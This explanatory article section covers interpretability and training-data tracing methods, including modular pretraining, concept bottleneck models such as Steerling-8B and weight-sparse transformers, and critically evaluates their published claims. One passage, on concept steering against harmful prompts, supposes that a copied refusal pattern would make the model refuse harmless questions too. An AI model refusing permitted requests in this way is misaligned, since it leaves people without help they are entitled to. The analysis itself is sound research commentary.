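| Subject | Full model | After removing the biology part |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 85% less | 99% less |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | – | 38% less |
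| General knowledge | – | 5% less |

Removing the biology part did more than suppress the model's knowledge of biology. The model then needed 350 steps of training on a mixture that included biology to reach the loss of an ordinary model. A model whose developers had filtered biology and related subjects out of its training data needed the same number of steps, while one treated with a post hoc method for removing knowledge needed only 50.

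But the full model had never learned biology well, because the biology text could update so few parameters. When the researchers relaxed the masks and reserved more neurons, the full model performed on biology like a model trained with 30% less computation, and after removal it still fell to the level of one trained with 88% less. Developers therefore have to choose between a model that learns a subject well and one from which they can cleanly remove it.

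The loss in medicine also makes it harder for the chatbot's developers to trace errors. If they switch off a biology source and a medical answer changes, the source may have contained the error, or the chatbot may have lost background knowledge it needed to answer correctly. A model trained without biology would also lose some of this knowledge, but less. Filtering out only the biology articles lowered performance in the related subjects by as much as training with 7% less computation would, compared with 38% for masking.

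### Modules in larger models

The most recent of these methods is GRAM, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. GRAM gives each chosen subject its own module, which consists of a small extra feedforward network in each layer. Labels on the training data determine which module is active, so no router has to learn this. Text about virology, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the shared parameters only with a probability that the developers choose.

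The researchers compared GRAM with separate models, each trained on filtered data. They measured performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. With the module for alien encounters switched on, a 26-million-parameter model of children's stories had a ratio of 0.99 on stories about alien encounters. Its ratio was 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off. A model that had never seen a story about deadlines scored 0.65, because it could predict much of the text from what it had learned from other stories, so the 0.61 does not mean that removal failed. The shared part also worked almost normally, with a ratio of 0.94 on the remaining subjects.

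Roland and colleagues also trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They report that the results of switching off modules were again close to those of filtering, including in models of up to 5 billion parameters. One training run replaced the five that filtering would have required.

This is the best evidence so far that switching off part of a model can imitate retraining it. But the evidence is average loss on whole subjects, which a single wrong dose barely changes. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches on each special subject also updated the shared parameters, so those parameters could hold a small error without noticeably changing the ratio for virology.

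### Keeping memorised text apart

Developers may also want to know whether the chatbot learned a general rule or memorised one leaflet that appears many times in its data. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), by Ghosal and colleagues, reserves a pool of neurons for memorised text. Each sequence activates its own subset of the pool, and a repeated sequence activates the same subset each time. Those neurons can then store what is specific to that sequence, while the shared neurons learn what many texts have in common.

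This method isolated memorised text in small models of a range of sizes trained on children's stories. The models had a high loss on repeated sequences after the pool was removed, while a normally trained model had a loss of almost zero. If the chatbot stopped giving the wrong dose once its developers removed the pool, memorised text would be a likely cause of the error.

The method depends on giving each repetition of a text the same identifier. It isolated memorised text less well when half of the identifiers differed from one repetition to the next. If developers computed the identifiers by hashing the text, two copies of a leaflet that differed by one comma would switch on different neurons. The method also failed when each sequence switched on too large a share of the pool. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that the neurons then lose the memorised text because too many other sequences change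 them.

### Whether the parts specialise

The main objection to these designs is that dividing a model into parts doesn't ensure that each part learns what its designers intended. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie studied this with artificial tasks that follow several rules, so they knew which module should handle which example. Systems given the correct assignment of rules to modules benefited from being modular, especially when there were many rules. Systems that had to learn the assignment during training tended to rely on some modules and neglect others, and their modules specialised poorly. Both problems grew worse with more rules.

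Ordinary mixture-of-experts models learn the assignment in this way, and their experts need not match any subject, let alone a data source. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses a language model to describe what individual experts respond to. For one expert in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, the description was verbs of achievement and overcoming after words such as modal verbs and adverbs. The grammatical part was right, but the restriction to achievement was wrong. Tokens that fitted the description did go to the expert, but they were only about a tenth of the tokens it received. This is one expert, presented in the paper as an example of a failed description, so it is weak evidence of how common such experts are. An expert like this may be useless for tracing, because text from every source contains verbs after modal verbs, and switching the expert off would disturb all of it.

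FlexOlmo's experts specialise more clearly because each has trained on one source. Mathematical text tends to activate the mathematics expert, but it often activates the public expert too, and the combination of active experts changes from layer to layer. Developers therefore still have to test experts by switching them off.

### Enforced and encouraged separation

Some of these designs prevent a source from changing the rest of the model, while others only make large changes less likely.

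| Design | What one source can change | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| SISA, with shards by source | Its own model | Enforced |
| FlexOlmo, without the final router tuning | Its own expert and row of the router | Enforced |
| Selective gradient masking | Reserved parameters, but unlabelled text can change everything | Enforced only for labelled text |
| BAR | Its own expert and, in later stages, shared parameters | Encouraged |
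| Gradient routing | Reserved neurons and some shared weights | Encouraged |
| GRAM | Its own module and, at a chosen rate, shared parameters | Encouraged |
| Memorisation sinks | Selected neurons and shared parameters | Encouraged |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | Any expert and all shared parameters | None by source |

Strict separation can work less well than a looser design when some of the data is unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, which gives the text to be removed its own expert and uses only one expert per layer for each prediction. Deleting that expert removed nothing unless every relevant story was labelled, because the unlabelled stories had trained the other expert without access to what the deleted one had learned. Absorption requires the parts to work together during training. Developers with reliable records of their sources can use strict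 separation, while those with patchy labels may do better with a design that lets a little of what is learned from one source spread to other parts of the model.

Both kinds of design have trouble with a failure that two sources cause together. Suppose the hospital conversations give the correct thyroid dose, "50 micrograms", and the pharmacy conversations abbreviate the units of other drugs, nearly always to "mg". A model trained on both might learn to give hospital doses in the pharmacy's style and answer "50 mg", even though neither dataset contains an error.

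With enforced separation, no parameters learn from both datasets, so this habit cannot form. That protects patients, but if the developers build a separated version of the chatbot to explain a failure in the ordinary one, the failure may not appear. With encouraged separation, the habit can form in the shared parameters, which learn from both datasets. The chatbot may then still answer "50 mg" with the hospital module, the pharmacy module, or both turned off, and the developers would wrongly conclude that neither source contributed to the failure.

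The same wrong answer can also arise in a strictly separated model if the router uses the hospital expert for the number and the pharmacy expert for the unit. Testing the four combinations of the two experts would reveal this, since the wrong answer appears only when both are on. FlexOlmo's seven removable experts give 128 combinations, and a developer could test all of them on one drug in an afternoon, whereas retraining 128 models would be impractical.

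## Can a model's output be computed from concepts people can name?

When the chatbot's developers switch off the hospital expert, they can see the dose change, but they can't see what the expert was doing, because nobody has given its parameters a meaning. In a concept bottleneck model, developers give some of the internal numbers a meaning in advance. The model first predicts which concepts from a fixed list apply to the input, then computes its answer from those predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) credits Koh and colleagues with introducing the design for classifiers in 2020. Training such a model requires labels for both the concepts and the right answer.

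Because the answer depends on the predicted concepts, a person can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes. Suppose Alice's classifier uses three concepts, each either 0 or 1, and computes

vehicle score = 3 × wheels − 2 × fur − 2 × legs,

where a positive score means "vehicle". For a car in long grass, the model predicts fur but no wheels or legs, so the score is −2 and the answer is "animal". Alice sets wheels to 1 and fur to 0. The score rises to 3 and the answer becomes "vehicle", so the fault was in the step from picture to concepts.

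Her mislabelled cars would cause a different fault. If cars were the only things with wheels in her data, the model would learn to count wheels towards "animal", perhaps with a weight of −3. It would then predict the concepts of a new car correctly and still give the wrong answer. Alice would find no concepts to correct, but the negative weight on wheels would give her a good reason to check her pictures of cars.

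### Concepts that carry more than their names

This test works only if a concept's value carries no more information than its name suggests. If it carries more, researchers call the problem leakage, and Madsen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) on it. In their example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. Changing the concept's value still affects the output exactly as calculated from the model's weights, but the name only partly describes what changed.

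Leakage is easy when concepts can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose the chatbot has a concept called "thyroid drug". During training, its value settles at 0.9 for questions where the model goes on to answer in milligrams and at 0.8 where it answers in micrograms. The output layer computes

preference for "mg" = 20 × (thyroid drug) − 17,

which gives +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. To a developer, both values mean that the question is about a thyroid drug, yet the difference between them decides the unit. Now the developer helpfully corrects 0.8 to 1, since the question certainly is about a thyroid drug. The preference jumps to +3, and the chatbot gives the wrong dose because of a true correction.

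One remedy, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to Koh and colleagues, is to train the two steps separately and give the second step the true concept labels instead of the predicted values. Training the second step then can't push the first to encode extra information in the decimals. But the second step also receives no information that is missing from the list of concepts. If no concept covers units, the chatbot has no way to choose between "mg" and "µg".

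A later variant for generative models adds a second set of concepts without names. These can represent whatever the named concepts miss, and an extra loss discourages the two sets from encoding the same thing. This removes much of the reason for leakage, but nobody can interpret the unnamed concepts. Steerling-8B, the largest model of this kind in its developers' published work, combines both remedies.

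### A list of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, a company whose chief executive is the same Julius Adebayo who wrote the thesis on debugging, released the model in February 2026. It has about 8 billion parameters. Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for the web pages, scientific papers and code on which such models train, so the company's researchers had software make one:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually of around 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.
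2. A language model with 24 billion parameters gave each chunk 10 to 15 tags on average. This produced 14 million different tags.
3. Software sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. The researchers dropped about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
4. They trained a smaller model to predict the resulting concepts and ran it on all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

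The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all are subjects, but about 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment.

The labels are fairly loose. A language model rated how relevant each concept was to its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 2 or higher, "at least minimally present", as a success. Concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.5, but Steerling learned from concepts that the smaller model predicted, and these averaged 2.94. Human raters' scores were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's on small matched samples.

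To test whether people recognise the concepts, the researchers first showed nine annotators lists of words unusually common in chunks with a given concept. The annotators saw no names and had to supply their own. Across 100 concepts, they judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27%, and an incoherent one in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written each name.

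| Name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The machine's name | 3.98 |
| A name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| The name of a different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| The name of a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The machine's names were therefore at least as good as the human ones on this small sample. But the study tested only the list, not Steerling, so a well-named concept in the training labels could still correspond to something else inside the model.

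The list is also of limited use for tracing a wrong dose, because its concepts mostly describe what a passage is about, and "50 micrograms" and "50 milligrams" can appear in passages about the same thing. Many failures are errors of detail like this, so the named concepts may be the same in a right answer and a wrong one.

### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, whereas most language models write one token at a time from left to right. For each token it computes a hidden state h, as other models do, and then divides it into three parts:

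h = k + u + ε

The known part is the weighted sum k = Σ kᵢKᵢ, where Kᵢ is a learned list of numbers for named concept i and kᵢ is that concept's weight. The unknown part, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times as many as the named ones. The residual is ε = h − k − u.

The output layer multiplies its input by a list of numbers W for each possible token. The logit for "mg" therefore splits in the same way:

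logit = k·W + u·W + ε·W

A single named concept contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W) to the logit. If "thyroid drug" has a weight of 0.5 and the dot product of its list and the list for "mg" is 4, it adds 2 to the logit for "mg".

Training combines four losses:

- The language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts the masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the labels. Each label applies to a whole chunk, so the software computes the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens. If three of them have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
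- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts. If the model predicted both parts perfectly, ε would be zero.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't duplicate each other.

The labels record only the concepts that the annotating model found, but the concept loss, as Madsen and colleagues write it, treats every other concept as absent. It therefore penalises Steerling for recognising a concept that the annotating model missed.

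To limit leakage, the researchers at first always replaced the predicted known part with one built from the labels, then gradually reduced this to half of the time during pretraining. In the other half, the language-modelling loss acted on the predicted values and could push extra information into them. The independence loss doesn't prevent this, because a named concept can carry hidden information that the unknown part lacks. The independence loss also detects only linear correlation.

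### What an exact sum shows

The division of each logit is exact, as Guide Labs says, because Guide Labs defines the residual ε as h − k − u. The three parts would add up to h even if k and u were random numbers. In normal use, the output layer receives the same hidden state it would have received without the split. The parts affect the output separately only when someone edits one and leaves the others alone, or during training, when the software replaces some parts with their targets and sometimes drops the residual.

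*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter version of the design, in which the model computed its output from k + u alone. Madsen and colleagues put the residual back because models trained without it lost too much capability in a test with about 1 billion parameters. They warn that a dominant residual could leave the division "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

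How much a developer can learn therefore depends on the share each part carries. Suppose the chatbot's logit for "mg" is

5 = 1 (known) + 6 (unknown) − 2 (residual).

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share by ignoring the signs and dividing the first two parts by all three:

(1 + 6) / (1 + 6 + 2) = 7/9 ≈ 0.78

Most of that share comes from unnamed concepts. The named ones supply only 1/9, or about 0.11. In an extreme case, the model could set k to zero and copy the entire hidden state into u. The measure would then be a perfect 1, even though named concepts contributed nothing.

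For Steerling, the share is 0.876 on average, but this figure doesn't show whether the model relies mainly on named or unnamed concepts. Morishige (2026), an engineer who ran the released model, found in *Can You See What's Inside?* that named concepts accounted for only 7% to 18% across the tokens of one short sentence. This suggests that the model relies mostly on unnamed concepts, but one sentence is too small a sample to establish that, and Morishige doesn't explain the calculation, so the result isn't directly comparable with 0.876.

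A large share for one token can also mislead, because the model's choice depends on the difference between logits. Suppose the two units compete like this:

| Part | Logit for "mg" | Logit for "µg" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Residual | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The chatbot's developers should break down the difference between the scores for "µg", the right unit, and "mg", the wrong one, which the same arithmetic allows. A ranking of the named concepts behind "mg" alone would probably put "thyroid drug" near the top, but the named concepts add just as much to the score for "µg". The wrong unit scores higher entirely because of the unnamed concepts.

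Even when a difference can be traced to a named concept, the trace goes back only one step. The concept's weight is itself the output of an ordinary network with billions of parameters, and the sum doesn't show why that network made the weight large. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe their guarantee as covering particular questions, not every neuron.

### Interpretable or only apparently so

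Some readers of the February announcement objected that training a model to match concept labels might only make it look interpretable. The model could learn to produce the expected labels in one part while computing its answer in another. A developer would then see sensible concepts next to every output, including the bad ones, and would be worse off than with no explanation.

Steerling's developers say that the model uses its concepts to compute its output. Each concept's list of numbers is part of the sum that produces the logits, so removing one changes the logits by a known amount. By contrast, a probe (a small classifier trained on a finished model's hidden states) can detect information that the model never uses.

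This answers part of the objection by showing that a concept's term affects the output. But the effect may be tiny, and most of the output can still come from u and ε. The result also doesn't show that the term represents the concept it is named after. Madsen and colleagues separate these two questions, and they count leakage as a failure of meaning that can occur even when the arithmetic is right.

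There is some evidence that the concepts' names reflect their meaning. For a sample of concepts, the researchers listed the tokens whose logits each concept raised most and asked a language model to rate how well these matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. No loss trains the model directly for this match, so the result is more convincing than a test of the labels would be. However, a concept could raise all the tokens that fit its name and also carry information about something else.

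The concept loss is less informative. Steerling's loss of 0.002 is an average over all the concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. With about eight labels per chunk, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of roughly 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February announcement, reports a better figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text. Given one passage with a concept and one without it, the model would score the first higher about 96% of the time. The labels for that test presumably came from the same annotating software, so the AUC measures agreement with the software more than with people.

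The announcement also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That supports the claim that k and u carry most of the useful information. To measure how much the named concepts contribute, one would also have to remove u and test the model with k alone.

### Tracing an answer to the prompt and the training data

Guide Labs offers two ways to explain an output besides concepts. The first identifies which words in the prompt mattered. Deleting a word from an ordinary model's input can make the input unlike anything in the model's training data, so the result may be a poor measure of the word's importance. Steerling trains on text with masked tokens, so a mask is a natural way to mark missing information.

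Integrated Gradients, the method used here, moves in small steps from the numbers that represent the mask to those that represent the word, and adds up how the logit responds along the way. Madsen and colleagues write that the model was trained on the states along this path, but that seems true only of the two ends. In training, a token is either masked or visible, so the model was never trained on the mixtures in between. Masking the word outright would be a cleaner test.

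The second method looks for related training data. The software averages the hidden states of a chunk of Steerling's output, and a small network trained for the purpose converts the average into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The software then searches an index for the most similar of the 11 billion training chunks. The conversion is needed because the index stores embeddings from the separate model that labelled the concepts, not Steerling's own representations.

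This departs from the researchers' own standard. Earlier in the paper, they argue that a similarity search is meaningful if it reflects the model's own representation, which is guaranteed when the encoder that feeds the prediction also does the search. Here, the similarity depends on a different model and on how well the translation works. The 96.8% accuracy they report for the index measures how often a search finds a training chunk when it starts from that chunk's own embedding. This shows that compressing the index did little harm, but it doesn't measure whether the search results influenced an answer.

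Madsen and colleagues say that the method searches for similar text and doesn't estimate what would happen without a given training example. The company's public statements have been much bolder. The February announcement calls Steerling the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its training data. On Hacker News, adebayoj, who had posted the announcement, wrote that the model could identify which training data caused an output. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) describes the retrieved texts both as the closest in meaning to the output and as the sources that shaped it.

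In an example from the March article, a search for passages related to the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" returned one about Abraham Lincoln, the 16th. The passage and the sentence are similar, but nobody could learn Obama's number from a text about Lincoln's. Likewise, a search that starts from the wrong thyroid dose might rank passages with the right unit as high as those with the wrong one.

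### The cost of the concepts

The added layer makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters. In a model with 10 million parameters, the same list of concepts would account for about 89%, but the share shrinks as the rest of the model grows. Running a labelling model with 0.6 billion parameters over 1.5 trillion tokens of training text adds roughly 2% to the computation used to train Steerling, if we count two operations per parameter for each token.

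Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This shows that a model with a concept layer can perform reasonably well. It doesn't show how much the layer itself affects the scores, since the other models also differ in their data, architecture and training.

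Madsen and colleagues trained many small masked and ordinary left-to-right models, with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the layer adds a small penalty that stays constant with scale.

The fits leave more doubt than this suggests. In the fitted formula, the loss is proportional to computation raised to some power, and a more negative power means faster improvement. With the layer, the power went from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for masked ones. If these trends continued, models with the layer would eventually overtake those without it, which is hard to believe. The researchers sensibly attribute this to the full list of concepts, which is far too big for the smallest models and makes them unusually bad, so the improvement with size looks steeper than it is. But this also makes the small models a poor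 guide to how much the layer worsens large ones.

A second formula, which allows for a minimum loss, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling. The actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. The researchers also predicted how readable the model would be, once from computation alone and once from its size and the amount of data.

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Steerling |
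|---|---|---|---|
| Share of logits from concepts, named or not | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's tokens and its name, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Correlation of known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

All three measures improved with scale among the small models. Madsen and colleagues point out that the correlation in Steerling was better than predicted. It was better than the first prediction but far worse than the second, which fitted the small models more closely. These predictions are too rough to support firm claims about much larger models, and none of the measures gives the named concepts' share separately.

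### Changing the output through a concept

If a concept has its own list of numbers, developers can try to strengthen or weaken it without retraining the model. To steer Steerling towards a concept, the software adds a multiple of that list to the hidden states in several layers. Unlike editing one term of the final sum, this also changes what later layers compute, so the exact contributions described above don't predict the effect of steering.

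Madsen and colleagues tested steering on a late pretraining checkpoint with 72 random concepts and compared it with putting each concept's name and description in the prompt. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on its quality. The researchers then combined the two scores in a way that penalises a low value on either.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
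|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering brought out the concept a little more strongly but made the text worse, and the prompt did better overall. Steering also worked poorly for rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers think this happened because the model had never encountered such changes in training, and they added a steering phase to the next stage, mid-training on a further 150 billion tokens.

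Weakening a concept can raise the logits of unrelated tokens, because every concept raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. If "academic publishing" adds 2 to the logit for "journal" and subtracts 1 from the logit for "breakpoints", then subtracting the concept lowers "journal" by 2 and raises "breakpoints" by 1. Madsen and colleagues saw a publishing concept promote "breakpoints" this way. They now subtract only the positive contributions, so the logits of unrelated tokens don't change.

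According to the March article, Guide Labs' Steerling gave harmful answers to 80% of a set of dangerous prompts, and controlling its concepts cut this to 29%. The company reports that this beat fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 corrected examples. One of its techniques copies the whole pattern of concepts from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto a new prompt. This would presumably make the model refuse harmless questions too, but the article gives no figures for those. The technique also works without anyone knowing which concept caused the harmful answer, so it is better evidence that concepts can control the model than that they can explain its failures.

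The chatbot's developers could use steering to test a suspected concept. They would need a comparison, as they do when they switch off an expert, so they would also have to weaken a few unrelated concepts.

### How Guide Labs debugged its own model

Steerling's score on the academic test MMLU peaked around the middle of pretraining and then fell by about a quarter. To find the cause, Madsen and colleagues compared the training schedule with the benchmark curves after the run had finished. They noticed that the decline began when the software was masking about half of the tokens, a share that later rose to 80%. With so much of the text hidden, the model had little context to learn from.

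They then tested this suspicion by training the final checkpoint, which scored 29.8%, on 10 billion more tokens with each of two masking schedules. The score rose to 41.6% when masking was spread evenly between light and heavy, and fell to 28% when it was centred on 80%. This experiment is close to counterfactual retraining, and is better evidence than most published investigations of deployed models provide. It shows that heavy masking hurts this kind of score, though only repeating the second half of pretraining could confirm that it caused the original decline.

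The researchers did this with saved checkpoints, a record of the schedule and a short rerun, not with the named concepts. The same methods would have worked just as well for a model without a concept layer.

### What outsiders have checked

Guide Labs ran the scaling experiments, the study of concept names and the steering tests itself, but it released the model's weights and code, so others can test the finished model even if they can't afford to repeat the training.

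Morishige did this on a desktop machine in March 2026 and confirmed that the basic functions work. When prompted about the most important thing in renting an apartment, the model wrote about location and nearby schools. With a landlord-tenant law concept added at a weight of 2, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction. At weights of 3 or more, the text collapsed into repeated tokens.

The concepts were harder to interpret. In the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", the strongest concept for "popular" was a reasonable match, with "popular" and "famous" as its top words. For "Python", it was one associated with programming terms such as "TypeInfo". Guide Labs had not yet provided a way to look up a concept by name, so Morishige had to guess what each one meant from the words it promoted. Morishige could find no independent benchmark results for the model at that time.

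## Can a model's internal computation be made sparse enough to follow?

The concept layer in Steerling gives names to some of the terms in the final sum, but an ordinary network still computes how much each term weighs. Some researchers have instead tried leaving the numbers unnamed and cutting most of the connections between them. If every neuron takes input from 1,000 others, a developer who goes back three layers from one neuron has a billion paths to examine. With five inputs each, there are 125, few enough for one person to examine. Researchers call a network sparse if most of its weights are zero, and dense if most aren't.

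### A last layer with few connections

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made only the last layer sparse. The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of them. In the network they used for ImageNet, each score had 2,048 terms. They kept the features and refitted the last layer, adding a penalty to the usual prediction error:

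penalty = λ × [α × (sum of absolute weights) + ½(1 − α) × (sum of squared weights)]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and α the mix of its two parts. The absolute values produce the zeros. Suppose the error from one weight w is ½(w − 0.3)², so that without a penalty the best weight is 0.3. If we add 0.5 × |w|, the best weight is exactly 0, because any move away from zero raises the penalty by more than it lowers the error. A squared penalty of ½ × 0.5 × w² would only shrink the weight to 0.2. A more useful feature, whose best weight without a penalty is 2, keeps a weight of 1.5 under the absolute-value penalty.

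The researchers fitted a series of last layers with different values of λ and picked the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. The table also shows the results of limiting each layer to its most heavily weighted features, ten per class for images and five for text.

| Task | Dense, all features | Sparse, all features | Dense, top features | Sparse, top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
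| ImageNet photographs | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5% | 90.4% | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 77.1% | 50.0% | 75.8% |

For text, the dense layer's top five features predict barely better than chance, so a developer who inspected only those would learn almost nothing about how the model decides. The sparse layer's top five features account for nearly all of its accuracy. Classifying the ten kinds of place is an exception, because the dense layer's top features did very well and sparsity lowered accuracy by six points.

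Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand the sparse layer better than the dense one. They showed paid annotators images of five features that a model used for a class, with their weights, but didn't name the class. The annotators then picked which of three photographs they thought the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

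### Tracing a wolf to the snow

Suppose a classifier learned about wolves mostly from winter photographs, and its sparse last layer computes

wolf score = 3 × snow + 1 × muzzle

dog score = 2 × collar + 1 × muzzle

The classifier mislabels a photograph of a husky in the snow as a wolf. For this photograph, the snow feature is 0.9, muzzle is 0.8 and collar is 0.5. A photograph of a wolf in the snow has the same values, except that collar is 0. To test whether the snow feature caused the error, the developer sets it to 0.

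| Photograph | Wolf score | Dog score | Wolf score without snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Wolf | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without the snow feature, the husky's dog score is higher than its wolf score, so the feature caused this error. But the real wolf now gets the same score for both classes, because snow was the only feature that distinguished it from a dog without a collar. Deleting the feature would replace one failure with another. The developer needs to retrain the model with photographs of wolves on grass.

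The developer also chose the name "snow" for the feature, which might respond to any white background. Photographing the husky in front of a white sheet would test this. Wong and colleagues ran a similar test by adding features that annotators had described to photographs. Adding water made the model predict "snorkel", and adding a chain-link fence made it predict "baseball player".

For more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. Annotators found the feature behind the wrong answer in about 71% of the misclassified images, but found a randomly chosen feature in only 17%. This suggests that the features that cause errors usually correspond to something visible.

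The researchers also examined a comment filter that other developers had retrained to stop treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. A sparse version of its last layer showed that the model now treated those words as evidence against toxicity. When "christianity" was added to toxic comments, the sparse version accepted 74.4% of them and the original accepted 62.2%, so the finding also applied to the developers' own model.

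But a sparse last layer, like Steerling's concepts, explains only the last step, not why the dense network before it detects snow.

### Transformers made mostly of zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended sparsity to the whole model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, including those that read in tokens. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

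After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If it may keep two out of four and a step produces 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, it keeps the first two. If the next step then raises the third weight from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the software keeps the third weight and sets the −0.4 to zero. A zeroed connection can come back because the software still calculates a gradient for every weight, including the zeros. Training starts with a dense model, and the number of weights kept usually falls over the first half of the run.

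The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the logits based only on the latest token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other.

### Isolating the circuit for one task

A circuit is a set of nodes, such as neurons, and the connections between them that together carry out a task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, for example whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. They then found a circuit for each task as follows:

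1. Give every node a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so that it no longer responds to the input.
2. Train the switches, but not the weights, to keep the loss on the task low with as few nodes as possible.
3. Pick the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token (e^−0.15).

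If the model can still do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen, the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is also necessary, the researchers froze the circuit and left the rest of the model running, and performance collapsed. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary text, the sparse models' circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as the dense models'.

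The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value raises the logit for the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure. The model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. It estimated the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it writes two closing brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. Two in 40 tokens give 0.05,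 so it wrongly writes only one. As the researchers predicted, long lists caused this error in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability. Putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list caused the model to make the opposite error.

This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the explanation predicted behaviour on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find it. But they studied three circuits closely, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

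### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. GPUs are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same produced smaller circuits and better predictions. So far this has worked only up to tens of millions of non-zero weights. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes going further without losing interpretability as a challenge. OpenAI's 2025 announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, also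 says the results don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

### Circuits that pruning invents

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work with models trained on children's stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. The researcher then tried a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". No model had learned to do this, yet pruning found a circuit that got it right more than 95% of the time. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

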